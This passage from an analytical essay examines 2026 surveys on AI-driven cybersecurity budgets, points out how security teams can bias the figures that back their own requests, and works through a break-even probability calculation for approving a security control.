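Articles from 2026 describe AI as a priority for security budgets but differ on how fast those budgets are growing. All three cited here cover the annual budget benchmark from IANS and Artico Search, which surveyed more than 500 security executives. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69 percent of CISOs made "AI for security" their main priority for new spending. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) describes overall growth as relatively modest, while *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) calls funding flat. Someone who read only the headlines could conclude either that budgets were rising or that they had stalled.

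"AI for security" mainly means using AI to defend the company, for example to sort alerts faster, rather than protecting the company's own AI systems. A CISO who cites the 69 percent to get money for testing a chatbot is therefore using the wrong figure. In a more relevant survey of 517 security leaders by ETR (2026), a technology research firm, protecting language models and other generative AI overtook cloud security as the top budget priority. Holmes, in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, reports that large companies plan to spend significantly more on monitoring how employees use AI and on AI models that find vulnerabilities.

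Even a top spending priority may get little new money. In ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), respondents reported that budgets rose 5 percent on average, and 58 percent said their budgets were too small to deal with AI-related risks. A 5 percent increase on a $10 million budget is $500,000 for all new purposes, which would pay for only a few reviewers and tools.

The security vendor Exabeam got much higher numbers from a survey of 750 IT decision-makers. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 95 percent of their organisations planned to raise security budgets in 2026, and 74 percent expected growth of at least 10 percent. These figures do not measure actual spending. Respondents named AI as both the main reason for budget increases and the first item they would cut if money got tight. Tarre links this to companies' difficulty justifying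 AI spending in business terms.

IBM reports that 85 percent of breached organisations plan to spend more on security because of the threat from advanced AI models. ComplexDiscovery shows that this figure covers only the organisations that knew of the new threats. IBM's researchers went back to the 602 organisations in May 2026, and 456 replied. About 356 of these knew of the threats, and 85 percent of them is roughly 303 organisations. That is 66 percent of those that replied, or up to 88 percent if the other 100 or so also planned to spend more. SecureWorld compares the 85 percent with the 64 percent who planned to spend more after their breach, and concludes that fear of new models now raises budgets faster than experience of a breach does, but the two groups are too different to support that conclusion.

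The security vendor Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries in 2026. *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Kitson, 2026) reports that about 85 percent called the safe use of AI assistants and automation a top priority for the next two years. Eight in ten said their companies expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. About 85 percent also felt largely aligned with their boards, up from less than two-thirds a year earlier, so agreement with the board apparently doesn't guarantee funding.

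CISOs may also be weakening their own case for larger budgets, because a director who hears that the controls are adequate has little reason to pay for more. About 86 percent believed that their controls adequately protected against risks from AI and other modern ways of working, yet more than 75 percent feared that employees were using AI in ways that could expose sensitive data. At least 61 percent must have held both views.

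No study seems to have tested which of the three arguments brings in the most funding. Most advice on the subject comes from companies that sell benchmarks, risk models or security tools, and each tends to recommend the kind of figure it sells.

### When the team that wants the money makes the estimate

The security team usually calculates the figures that support its own budget request. It chooses the denominator of a coverage rate, the peers for a comparison and the probability assigned to a loss. At the invented company, the CISO could ask for reviewers by citing that only 20 percent of systems have a current review, and defend the team's record by citing that 80 percent of listed systems were reviewed before launch.

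CISOs may also have a personal interest in a larger role in AI. The *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) found that US CISOs who oversaw all seven AI security functions in a salary survey were twice as likely to get a raise of more than 10 percent. This doesn't show that anyone exaggerated a risk to get a raise. More capable CISOs may get both more responsibility and more pay, and company size mattered more than AI.

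Nakash cites surveys in which about 79 percent of security leaders felt pressure from their boards to play down the severity of cyber risks. A CISO who overstates a risk when asking for money might therefore understate it a year later, when the board asks what the money achieved.

A company can limit both kinds of bias by dividing the work. The finance department can estimate what an incident would cost, internal auditors can check the coverage figures, and the security team can estimate the probability and write down its reasons. If the team also records its forecasts, the board can compare them with what happened. A year without an incident doesn't disprove a single forecast of 10 percent, but if the team makes fifty such forecasts for different risks and none of the incidents occurs, it has probably been overstating the probabilities. If the forecasts were accurate and the incidents independent,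 that would happen only about 0.5 percent of the time.

The usual defence of uncertain figures is that a rough estimate is better than none. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen make this case in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). A board has to decide on the budget anyway, and without an estimate it will rely on intuition or a coloured chart, which can be just as wrong and harder to check. This argument supports reporting a range of probabilities with reasons attached, but it does little to defend the Reco template, which leaves out the probability.

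Often the board doesn't need a precise probability, only to know whether it is above the break-even point, where the control exactly pays for itself:

break-even probability = yearly cost of the control ÷ (share of the risk it removes × cost of the incident)

A $100,000 tool that removes 40 percent of the risk of a $4 million leak breaks even when the annual probability of a leak is 100,000 ÷ (0.40 × 4,000,000), or 6.25 percent, which is one leak every 16 years. The break-even probability rises to 12.5 percent if the leak would cost $2 million and falls to about 3 percent if it would cost $8 million.

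If the people who know the systems best estimate an 8 to 15 percent chance of a $4 million leak each year, that rough range is good enough to approve the tool. If they estimate 3 to 12 percent, the tool could easily cost more than it saves. The company could then test the assistants to narrow the range, or first remove the assistants' access to records they don't need, which may cost far less than $100,000.
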